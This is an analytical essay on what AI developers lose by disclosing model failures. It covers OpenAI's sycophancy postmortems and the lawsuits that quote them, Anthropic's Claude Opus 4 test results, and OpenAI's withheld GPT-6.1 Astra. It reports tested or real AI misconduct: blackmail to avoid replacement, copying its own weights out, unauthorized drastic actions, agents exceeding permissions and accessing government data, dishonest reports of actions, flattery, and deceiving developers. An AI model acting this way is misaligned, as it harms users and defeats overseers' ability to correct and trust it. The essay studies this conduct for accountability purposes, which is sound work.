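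OpenAI's later tests focused more on the harms that flattery can cause. In October 2025, it added tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. For GPT-5.5, it used simulated users who held long conversations about mental health, self-harm and reliance, and adapted to the model's replies. It checked every reply for violations, whereas its standard tests check only the last one. This better matches how people got into trouble with GPT-4o, since a conversation can go wrong gradually.

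However, OpenAI has become less open about sycophancy itself. The GPT-5.5 card has no sycophancy score in its safety, health or hallucination sections. The GPT-6 Astra card has no sycophancy heading under model safety, health, hallucinations or alignment. The October 2026 card for two related models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a new section on a mental health benchmark but no sycophancy heading under model safety or health. OpenAI may still run the 2025 test on every model, and it never promised to publish the results, but readers of these sections can't tell whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted. Tests of emotional reliance are an imperfect substitute because a model could pass them all and still praise a hopeless business plan.

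The fifth promise concerned the Model Spec. OpenAI conceded in May 2025 that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that it needed strong evaluations to back them. The sycophancy test covers one of those goals. OpenAI's tests for users under 18 cover several more, and the GPT-6 Astra card links them to the Model Spec's principles for teenagers. One of these tests covers emotional reliance, and GPT-6 Astra did better on it than its predecessor.

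OpenAI has kept adding to the Model Spec, and in August 2026 it clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. That bears directly on sycophancy, since a flattering model tends to accept whatever the user assumes. But OpenAI is still some way from publicly showing a test for every goal in the Model Spec, which Adler had asked for.

The record on communication is also mixed. OpenAI now announces kinds of changes it used to make without comment. On 22 January 2026, it wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that it was updating GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the default personality more conversational. It explained the purpose of the change and how users could choose a different style, but didn't include the new wording in the entry.

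OpenAI had also promised to explain the known limitations of each incremental update. It does publish unflattering results for its large releases, including the omitted obstacles in GPT-6.2, but it has been less consistent with smaller ones. It released an update on 3 October 2025 but did not publish the safety evaluations until 27 October. The January entry describes only benefits. OpenAI wrote that the model would be "better at adapting its tone contextually", which recalls the line in the old GPT-4o prompt about matching the user's vibe. OpenAI had ruled out that line as the cause of the April failure, but the entry does not mention whether the company had checked if a model that adapts its tone more readily also agrees with users more often.

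## What did the admission cost OpenAI in court and with regulators?

Lawyers have quoted OpenAI's postmortems against it in at least three private lawsuits, and Florida's attorney general quoted the first one in another case. The litigation is still under way, so nobody can yet say how much the posts will cost OpenAI. Most of the evidence in these complaints comes from chat logs and from other documents OpenAI has published. The lawyers have made surprisingly little use of the second post's most damaging admissions, that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and had overruled its own testers.

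### What the complaints quote

A complaint opens a lawsuit by setting out the plaintiff's allegations, which the defendant can dispute and a court has yet to test.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August and amended their complaint in October. Their lawyers at Edelson PC allege in *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* that OpenAI built GPT-4o to flatter and validate users "even in moments of crisis". They write that OpenAI admitted it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time", so that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

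Both quotations come from the 29 April post, but the lawyers give no date for them. OpenAI was describing the April update, which began reaching users 13 days after Adam's death. He may have used the March version in his last two weeks. Altman also seems to have found that version too flattering, but OpenAI did not discuss it in either post.

In the Raine case, Edelson PC relied more on other OpenAI publications than on the postmortem. The firm compared successive versions of OpenAI's behavior guidelines to argue that in May 2024 the company dropped a rule telling ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. It also cited results from the GPT-5 system card, in which GPT-4o's score on requests for self-harm instructions fell from 100% on single questions to 73.5% in longer conversations, and quoted a post of 26 August 2025 in which OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade"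 as a conversation grows. These documents bear more directly on Adam's death because they concern self-harm and are not limited to the April update.

ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, that his mathematics could break the internet's encryption. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's amended complaint from December 2025, *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc*, this began in May 2025 with a question about pi. Brooks spent more than 300 hours with the chatbot in three weeks and asked it over 50 times for a reality check. His lawyers allege that it assured him each time that the discovery was real.

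Brooks's lawyers quote both postmortems. They write that OpenAI admitted an update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", and continue:

> But the purported rollback did not stop what happened to Allan.

The lawyers date this admission to April, although the phrase comes from the 2 May post. They also cite OpenAI's statement in that post that it "introduced an additional reward signal based on user feedback", which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. They allege that OpenAI "deliberately adjusted" the training to favor user satisfaction. They leave out that OpenAI had described the resulting behavior as unintended and its diagnosis as an early assessment.

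Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* follows the same pattern. Irwin, a cybersecurity professional in Wisconsin, spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August 2025 after ChatGPT praised his theory of faster-than-light travel. His lawyers quote OpenAI's phrase "noticeably more sycophantic" and allege that the rollback "did not reverse what was happening to Jacob". Irwin had started discussing physics with ChatGPT by April, so he may have used the April update for a few days, but his crisis came in late May.

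All three complaints contain almost the same paragraph quoting the 29 April post. Lawyers commonly reuse text between similar cases, and the Brooks complaint seems to do so, since it uses the wrong pronoun at one point ("her job and apartment"). This explains how one sentence about a single update ended up in lawsuits over other versions of GPT-4o.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 (*Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC*), accusing the company of unfair and deceptive practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeking to hold Altman personally liable. The attorney general lists Raine, Brooks and three other GPT-4o users, and says OpenAI "has since admitted" that the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The complaint also describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI "rolled out in 2025", although researchers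 had measured it in earlier OpenAI models by 2023.

| Lawsuit | When the plaintiff or user was talking to ChatGPT | Postmortem quoted | Was the April update in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | September 2024 to 11 April 2025 | 29 April | No |
| Brooks | Mainly May 2025 | Both | No |
| Irwin | Mainly April to August 2025 | Both | For a few days at most |
| Florida | Various periods | 29 April | The complaint does not separate the versions |

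OpenAI made this blurring easier by not giving the April update its own name.

### How OpenAI has responded

OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, blamed his misuse of the product in breach of its terms, and argued that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

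That argument would be harder to make against Brooks. His conversations were in May 2025, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a post on 2 May that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Brooks is suing partly for failure to warn, and Tech Justice Law Project describes California's duty to warn as covering dangers that a manufacturer knew or could have known about. The post is close to direct evidence that OpenAI knew. In their account of the facts, his lawyers rely on warnings by safety staff, industry research and other signs of risk, and do not quote that passage.

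Most of this litigation is still at an early stage. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law Project and other lawyers had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California state courts before October 2026. The courts have joined many of them in one coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, to avoid deciding the same questions separately. The group filed four more complaints on 14 October and expects them to be added to that proceeding.

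### Can plaintiffs use an explanation as evidence?

Courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Section 1220 of California's Evidence Code makes an exception for a party's own statements, so plaintiffs can use OpenAI's writing against it, even if nobody at the company thought the writing was damaging at the time.

OpenAI can still put the quotation in context and argue that it is wrong or irrelevant. A judge can also exclude evidence if the risk of misleading the jury or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. OpenAI would have a strong objection in the Raine case, since jurors could easily mistake a sentence about the April update for a description of the model Adam used.

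The law protects companies more when they make repairs than when they make statements. If a railway installs a gate at a crossing after an accident, many courts would not let the injured person use the gate as proof of carelessness, because allowing it might discourage companies from making repairs. Section 1151 of the Evidence Code applies this rule to "remedial or precautionary measures" that a plaintiff offers as proof of negligence or other culpable conduct.

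However, California does not apply the rule to strict product liability, in which a plaintiff has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The state's supreme court decided this in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). After an accident involving one of its off-road vehicles, the manufacturer had switched the gearbox from aluminum to iron, and the court allowed the jury to hear about the change. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer would not leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep a repair from being used as evidence. Since 1997, the federal rule has also barred using later repairs to prove a product defect.

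The Raines are suing for strict liability and negligence. If the court accepts their claim that ChatGPT is a product, a jury could consider the rollback and OpenAI's later safety changes in deciding strict liability, but not as proof of fault in deciding negligence. The judge would have to explain that limit to the jurors.

Brooks is in a different position, because section 1151 covers only measures that a company takes after the event. OpenAI had withdrawn the update and promised its six changes before Brooks's crisis developed. He could therefore cite these steps even to prove negligence, for example by arguing that OpenAI had recognized a danger and done too little about it. The same applies to most of Irwin's case.

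Section 1151 probably does not protect OpenAI's explanation of why the April update went wrong. The section covers steps that would have made the accident less likely if the company had taken them earlier, such as a sycophancy test or a rule letting testers block a launch. OpenAI could not have written the explanation until after the failure, so it could not have made the failure less likely.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed on a similar question. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), one court held that tests done after a crash to find its cause were not repairs. In *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), another court protected a police department's internal investigation as it would a repair. Neither decision binds California's state courts, but the wording of section 1151 favors the first approach. Under section 1151, OpenAI would therefore struggle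 to exclude its statements about the missing test and the testers' doubts, but would have a better chance of excluding its promises from the Raines' negligence claim.

This gives companies a reason to fix a fault without explaining it in public, since the law offers some protection for the repair but little for the explanation. But plaintiffs whose cases go forward can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, so a private analysis may come out anyway, unless the company's lawyers commissioned it and can keep it confidential.

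### Attention from regulators

Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief made fuller use of the postmortems than any of the complaints did. Four former senior technologists at federal agencies that enforce consumer protection or antitrust law wrote it. They compared OpenAI's promises of "rigorous measurement" and "proactive risk mitigation" with its admissions about the missing test and the testers' doubts. A government lawyer would make much the same comparison in a deception case, which depends on the difference between what a company told the public and what it was doing.

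The brief ends with questions for OpenAI about who authorized the release, how the update scored on internal safety measures, and which reports from testers had described sycophantic behavior. Another question is how OpenAI told users, after the rollback, that they had been talking to a model that could validate doubts or encourage impulsive actions. Some of these questions rely on details known only from the 2 May post, but the failure itself led to the brief. The immediate prompt was a New York Times article about people whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions.

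Brooks's lawyers may have drawn on Georgetown Law's brief. Their claim that OpenAI favored "user satisfaction metrics" and "immediate gratification" repeats phrases the brief used to interpret OpenAI's description of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. If so, Georgetown turned OpenAI's cautious account of a training change into a criticism, and the lawyers turned that criticism into an allegation of deliberate wrongdoing.

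Regulators have also shown interest in sycophancy more generally. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. In December, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs and asked for safeguards such as outside audits. Both actions covered several companies, so they are weak evidence that regulators targeted OpenAI because of its admission.

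In June 2026, a group of states led by New York sent OpenAI subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. 新智元's *OpenAI遭多州传票围剿，AI怎么说话都要查* (2026), a Chinese article based on Wall Street Journal reporting, lists "model sycophancy" among the subpoenas' subjects, along with advertising, user retention and health data. Such a demand could require OpenAI to hand over the test results and staff messages it left out of its posts, including any from the Slack channel on sycophancy.

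On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The states present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also cite OpenAI's admissions, but the ones Bernard and Hendrix mention concern a recent incident involving autonomous agents and the AI company Hugging Face. Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of such agents.

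OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports this reply and notes that the states were following a strategy that had won $942 million from Meta. That figure gives an idea of what OpenAI could lose, but the Meta cases were about social media and did not depend on anything like a postmortem.

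California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, sued on similar grounds in November. The state's attorney general accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Counting Florida, that makes at least ten states.

### The cost of the failure and the cost of admitting it

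The postmortems added little to the plaintiffs' evidence about how ChatGPT behaved, but much more about what OpenAI had done before the release.

| What a plaintiff might want to prove | Evidence without the postmortems | What the postmortems added |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flattered this user | The user's chat logs | Nothing |
| Many users had similar experiences | Screenshots, news reports, Altman's posts on X | Official confirmation |
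| OpenAI's training encouraged flattery | Outside research on user feedback | The new thumbs signal and its likely effect |
| OpenAI knew flattery could be dangerous | Earlier research and complaints | A public acknowledgment on 2 May 2025 |
| OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy | Nothing public at the time | A direct admission |
| Staff had doubts about the April update | Employees' accounts, from November 2025 | A direct admission |

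A plaintiff can establish a lot alone from chat logs, as Brooks's show. Adler ran one of Brooks's long conversations with ChatGPT through classifiers, automated tools for labeling text, that OpenAI had helped develop. They flagged more than 80% of ChatGPT's 200-odd messages for excessive validation, about 86% for unwavering agreement and about 91% for telling Brooks he was special. The Florida Attorney General presents the last two figures as if they described all of Brooks's communications with ChatGPT, but they come from that one conversation, and Adler noted that the rate varied between conversations.

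Brooks also has an email in which an OpenAI support agent told him that his experience revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards". The email is more useful to him than a blog post about a version he was not using, because it is a company statement about his own case.

The complaints also rely on ChatGPT's own admissions, which are far weaker evidence than a written explanation from OpenAI. Brooks and Irwin's mother each confronted ChatGPT about what had happened and got admissions of serious failures in reply. Tech Justice Law Project attached one of these self-assessments to the Irwin complaint as an exhibit. But a model that tends to agree with users will also tend to agree when they accuse it, and it has no special access to OpenAI's decisions. ChatGPT had also told Brooks that it had reported his case to OpenAI's staff, which it had no ability to do.

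For most plaintiffs, the most useful admission in either postmortem is that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI's remark that the model had become "noticeably more sycophantic" applies only to the April update, as do the testers' doubts. But if OpenAI had no sycophancy test for releases in April 2025, it almost certainly had none when it released the versions that Raine and Brooks used. Yet Brooks's lawyers and Florida's attorney general do not mention the missing test in their accounts of the facts. The Raines' lawyers also leave it out of their long section on rushed safety testing, which is mostly about GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of evaluation into one week and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

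One possible reason is that the admission doesn't fit the lawyers' account. Edelson PC argues that Adam's death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". In its second post, OpenAI described changing several things at once and failing to check for an obvious side effect. That would support the Raines' claim of carelessness, but it could weaken their claim that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic product. The lawyers may also have overlooked the passage or be saving it for trial.

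OpenAI has received little credit for its candor in these cases. The Raines' lawyers allege that the company "failed to even acknowledge the safety problems until this suit was filed" in August 2025. Yet they also quote a post from four months earlier in which OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic answers could cause distress. They treat its August statement about long conversations as proof that it had been hiding the problem, and dismiss its later parental controls as cosmetic. Plaintiffs' lawyers have an incentive to present a defendant's conduct in the worst light, so these arguments do not show how a judge or jury would see it.

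Silence would not have kept the central facts private for long either. Employees told the New York Times about the testers' doubts within seven months. The missing test might have taken longer to emerge, because plaintiffs would have had to know what to look for and get far enough in court to demand the records. OpenAI spared them that work by disclosing that the test was missing, though they have hardly used the disclosure so far.

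## How were reports of misbehaviour in pre-release tests received?

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had blackmailed an engineer in an invented scenario. The disclosure brought alarmed headlines and anger from users, though several people who follow AI closely praised the company for publishing it. OpenAI had an easier reception in September 2026, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become less honest about its actions and less careful to ask permission. Most reporters led with the company's decision rather than the model's behavior. There is little evidence that either disclosure led many customers to leave.

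### The blackmail scenario

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, three weeks after OpenAI's second post, and published a 120-page system card. In one group of tests, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

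The model tried blackmail in 84% of runs of the scenario when the emails described its successor as more capable but with the same values, and even more often when they implied that the successor had different values. Earlier Claude models also blackmailed the engineer, but less often.

Anthropic openly acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. It had designed the test so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model, though more common than in earlier ones. That is compatible with the 84% figure, which only describes the model's behaviour in a scenario built to elicit blackmail.

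In a few cases from other tests, the model copied its own weights to an outside server after finding evidence that its creators were about to retrain it for a Russian mercenary group. Anthropic described this evidence as "stretching the limits of plausibility".

Two less dramatic disclosures deserved at least as much attention. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. In Apollo's tests, the model schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to the early version's willingness to obey harmful system prompts, a problem it had not yet corrected. It also noted that most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that the scenarios used placeholder company names. It still called the increase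 over its previous model "highly concerning". Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model, but concluded from similar tests of its own that the problem was now about as small as in other released models.

The other disclosure was a training mistake. Early versions would readily help plan terrorist attacks if instructed to in the system prompt, and Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It restored the data, made other changes and judged the problem largely solved. Like OpenAI's mistake in April, this was a change in training with an unintended effect, but Anthropic caught it before release.

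Anthropic had also tested for sycophancy, which OpenAI had admitted failing to do, and found nothing serious. Overall, it concluded that the worrying behavior did not amount to a major new risk.

### What the headlines left out

Several outlets presented a result from an artificial test as a statement about the model. Neither Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) nor Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* mentions a test in its headline. The Ynetnews headline also misidentifies the victim, who was an invented employee of a fictional company. Fortune (2025) left the word "test" out of its headline too, but began its summary by calling the setting "a fictional test".

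PC Gamer's headline centred on the 84% figure and kept Anthropic's word "rollouts", a specialist term for test runs that other readers could easily take to mean product launches. It also presented Apollo's finding on "strategic deception" as if it applied to the model Anthropic had released. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* was an exception, though the article has the subheading "When Claude Fought Back".

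All five outlets explained in the text that the setting was fictional or a test, so anyone who read past the headline could learn the most important fact. The outlets differed in how much they said about the limits on the model's choices. IBTimes UK mentioned that the model had no ethical alternative. Ynetnews wrote that testers had prompted the model "to consider its available courses of action", which suggests a wider choice than it had.

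Anthropic later tested 16 models, including some from other developers, in similar situations and stressed that the problem was not unique to Claude. This made the comparison with rivals fairer, but it was hardly reassuring about AI models in general. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison called the blackmail one of the system card's "most entertaining details" and said the media attention to the original finding was unsurprising.

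### Anger about "ratting"

People were angrier about a different finding. Anthropic put the model in scenarios where its user was doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line (a way to control a computer by typing instructions), and told it something like "take initiative". The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking the user out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police.

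The trouble began on launch day, when Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, posted on X that the model would contact the press or regulators, lock the user out, or do all of these "if it thinks you're doing something egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial. VentureBeat quoted the post and called the behavior a "ratting" mode. It first described this as a feature, then corrected its article because Anthropic had not designed the model to do it.

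Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context. According to BGR, Bowman wrote that the behaviour was not a new feature and was "not possible in normal usage", because it had appeared only in tests with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. Headline writers had removed the context from the blackmail result, but here an Anthropic employee had first omitted the context by stating as a general fact something the company had seen only under particular conditions.

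Bowman's correction was also too strong. In the system card, Anthropic advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action in ethically questionable situations, because the model might act wrongly if it had incomplete or misleading information. That advice would be pointless if customers could not cause the behavior. Programmers often give AI models access to a command line, and a customer could easily write "take initiative" in a prompt without thinking about whistleblowing.

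This helps explain why people reacted more strongly to Claude reporting suspected wrongdoing than to the blackmail. Anyone who gave Claude access to company files could imagine it mistaking legitimate work for fraud, while few customers could imagine themselves as the engineer with the affair, so the complaint was about loyalty as well as safety. Some people may think a model should report a faked drug trial, and Anthropic wrote that such intervention was "perhaps appropriate in principle", but a customer may not want to pay for an assistant that decides when to intervene.

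### Praise and the fear of frightening people

Goldman (2025) defended Anthropic in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, published five days after the launch. Friends and colleagues had called the findings "scary" and "crazy", but Goldman called them "transparent". Anthropic had received much criticism for revealing the reporting behavior, and some critics argued that the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman thought hiding such results would eventually cause more distrust.

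Goldman blamed the headlines for scaremongering, not Anthropic. Goldman argued that a frightening story about an evil AI is not very useful if it leaves people wondering whether their chatbot is plotting against them. Goldman wanted developers to publish more and everyone to give the public more context, but conceded that nobody seemed to have worked out how to do both. Four days earlier Fortune, where Goldman worked, had itself run a headline that didn't mention the test.

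Lambert defended Anthropic's disclosure for a similar reason. Goldman quotes him as writing that "the people who need information on the model are people like me", meaning the minority who follow the technology closely so that it doesn't cause serious unintended harm. Willison called the system card "so much fun" and quoted the blackmail passage at length. Both men had also welcomed the more detailed of OpenAI's two explanations. Their approval suggests that this specialist audience values detail whether a failure happens in public or in a laboratory, but we can infer little from it about customers.

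Before the launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, who led Anthropic's AI platform product, had told Goldman that the company shared its safety standards to put pressure on all developers to improve, in what it calls a "race to the top". Goldman feared that rivals would instead see the backlash and disclose less. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April, and Google had published a thin one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Both cases came before the backlash, so they show that rivals were already reluctant to disclose, but not that the backlash made them more reluctant.

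Anthropic kept reporting misbehavior in its tests. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, published in August, has a section on "agentic misalignment", Anthropic's name for behavior like the blackmail. The company could easily have left such results out of an addendum for a minor new version, so it had probably not decided that publishing them did it more harm than good.

Interest in the model's whistleblowing lasted longer. In July 2026, fourteen months after the first "ratting" stories, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected Claude's concerns and told it to stop raising them. Claude kept raising them, helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing.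 The Bureau made clear in its first sentence that this was a research scenario, but the lead researcher thought the findings exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.

The commercial effect is harder to detect. Goldman reported distrust among social media users, but no canceled contracts or fall in sales. Many of the critics may never have been customers, and someone who criticizes a finding on X can keep using the product at work.

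### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) was based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and finishing difficult tasks without human help, but Jain said it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas and was not reliable enough to release.

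GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also had problems with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning whether a model stays within what the user has allowed. It would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Jain told the Journal that the improvement and the fault were connected. Pearl quotes Jain on the need to find a line between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. A model that gives up easily is of little use, but persistence may lead it to bypass restrictions. Beaumont (2026) reports a similar explanation in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, along with Jain's statement that this version "didn't quite meet the bar".

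OpenAI disclosed much less about these tests than Anthropic had about its own. Neither Beaumont nor Pearl reports a score, a pass mark or an example conversation. Readers learned in general terms what the model did wrong, but not how often it did so or how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra. Withholding the model protected users, but it also removed the usual occasion for publishing the evidence, because OpenAI may never publish a system card for a model it withholds.

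News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. The Journal wrote that OpenAI was "scrapping" the release, while Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called it a delay. Both descriptions are partly true. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI gave up on this version but planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

### What makes a tested behavior hypothetical?

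Claude Opus 4 reached the public, but few users would ever recreate the far-fetched conditions of the blackmail test. GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved in a way that people could expect to meet in ordinary work, and its faults stayed hypothetical only because OpenAI withheld the model. Someone might ask a model to tidy up their email, then discover that it had deleted messages and reported doing something else. Pearl mentions a similar real case, in which an AI agent deleted a Meta researcher's entire inbox without permission.

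A rough calculation shows why this matters more than how shocking the behavior sounds:

> expected incidents = number of uses × share of uses with the necessary conditions × rate of misbehavior under those conditions

Anthropic's 84% applies only to the last term. Suppose that one use in 10 million resembled the blackmail scenario, and that a model went beyond its permission in 1% of the tasks where it should ask. All the figures in the table except the 84% are invented.

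| Behavior | Share of uses with the conditions | Rate under those conditions | Incidents per billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 1 in 10 million | 84% | 84 |
| Acting without permission | 1 in 10 | 1% | 1,000,000 |

The real number of blackmail attempts would probably be even lower, because a model in a real company could usually make its case instead. The table doesn't include severity, though, and most unauthorized actions would do far less harm than blackmail. The first share can also change. Anthropic warned that people would probably give Claude Opus 4 more powerful tools than they gave its earlier models, and a model that reads a company's email is closer to the scenario than one that only answers questions.

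The whistleblowing result falls between these two. It required a user who appeared to be doing something terrible, which is uncommon, but also access and instructions that customers might well provide. Bowman treated it as purely a product of testing, but the system card's advice to customers was written as if it were a small practical risk, which seems more accurate.

Test results are also hard to interpret because the model may not believe the situation is real. The finished Claude Opus 4 sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was probably in a safety test. A model that believes it is being tested might behave better than it would in real life, because it expects someone to be watching, or it might behave worse, because it assumes nobody will get hurt.

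On the day the Journal reported the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, attacked open-source software projects and used fake identities to deceive developers. It did this at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, though it often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behavior concerning. Jackson quotes him explaining that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it also attacked targets it had stated were real. An artificial test therefore can't be dismissed just because the model suspects it is being tested, particularly if it misbehaves anyway.

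### Credit, alarm and suspicion

Nine news reports on the GPT-6.1 Astra decision all began their headlines with OpenAI and its decision. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, both used Jain's mild phrase in the headline. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) was equally neutral, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) included the testing context that many headlines about Claude had left out.

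Two outlets used harsher words. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, described a model that had performed poorly as having failed. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, was the most alarming. Jain had said the model was not always honest with users about its actions, which is arguably lying, but "cheated" goes further than the two faults described to the Journal.

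Pearl deliberately played down the danger, writing in the Gizmodo article's subheading that the model "mostly just screwed up" and did not seem to have become "a diabolical hacker". Pearl thought the faults could be catastrophic for people who let such models operate their computers, but regarded OpenAI's decision not to ship the model as an ordinary one about a faulty product, and gave the company credit for it.

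OpenAI withheld its model, which gave reporters a decision to write about that most people would consider responsible. Anthropic had released its model, so journalists had only the model's behavior and the uncomfortable fact that people could now use it to write about. The circumstances also differed. Beaumont placed OpenAI's decision within a wider industry effort to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization.

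Those incidents limited how much credit OpenAI received. Jackson, writing in the newsletter Transformer, thought it deserved "a fair bit" of credit for the decision, but argued that nobody should have to trust the company to make it. That objection would apply even if OpenAI had described its tests perfectly. He wrote that the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks after its agents accessed Australian government medical data. He wanted governments to assess models before release, because every developer has a financial incentive to launch the best model and OpenAI's rivals might be less careful.

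Jackson also expected people to accuse OpenAI of canceling the launch "to juice investor and public interest". He agreed that AI executives' exaggerations had helped make their products seem powerful, but thought many people in the industry were sincere about the dangers. Investors had recently been reacting badly to talk of AI safety problems, so the announcement was a risky way to please them. It also came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when the company would normally want to show off its best work. The cancellation could still have helped OpenAI's reputation, especially on the eve of a White House meeting about accountability, but these circumstances make a publicity stunt a poor explanation for giving up a nearly finished product.

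The clearest sign of lost business in either case also comes from Jackson, who saw users promising to switch to Anthropic's models. They were objecting to the delay of a better model, not to the admission that it had misbehaved. Such promises are easy to make, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so users who wanted a newer model did not have to leave to get one. The announcement could not have caused the fall in share prices that Jackson mentions, because the fall came first.

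The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cited its admissions about the Hugging Face incident. That incident was a stronger basis for a lawsuit than GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour in testing because it affected an outside company, whereas Astra had not reached any customers who could claim that it harmed them.

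## Is explaining a shipped failure punished less than disclosing a test result?

A developer is probably punished less for explaining a failure that users have already seen than for disclosing one that only its own tests had found, because most of the bad news is already out. This applies only to what people already knew. OpenAI's second postmortem also contained new admissions, which drew the harshest headlines. Apart from any reaction to the explanation, a shipped failure can hurt people, who can then sue. This answer is tentative because the evidence comes from a handful of very different cases and from experiments in other fields.

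### Measuring the cost of disclosure

Journalists can punish a company with hostile stories, users can leave, people can sue, regulators can investigate, and rivals can use the bad news to win customers. These don't always happen together. For example, a company may get terrible headlines and keep all its users.

The disclosure penalty is the developer's losses with the disclosure minus its losses without it. A positive penalty means that disclosing left the company worse off, and a negative one means that it helped. The penalty excludes losses the failure would have caused anyway. Allan Brooks, for example, had his chat logs and would have had grounds to sue OpenAI even if the company had never published a postmortem.

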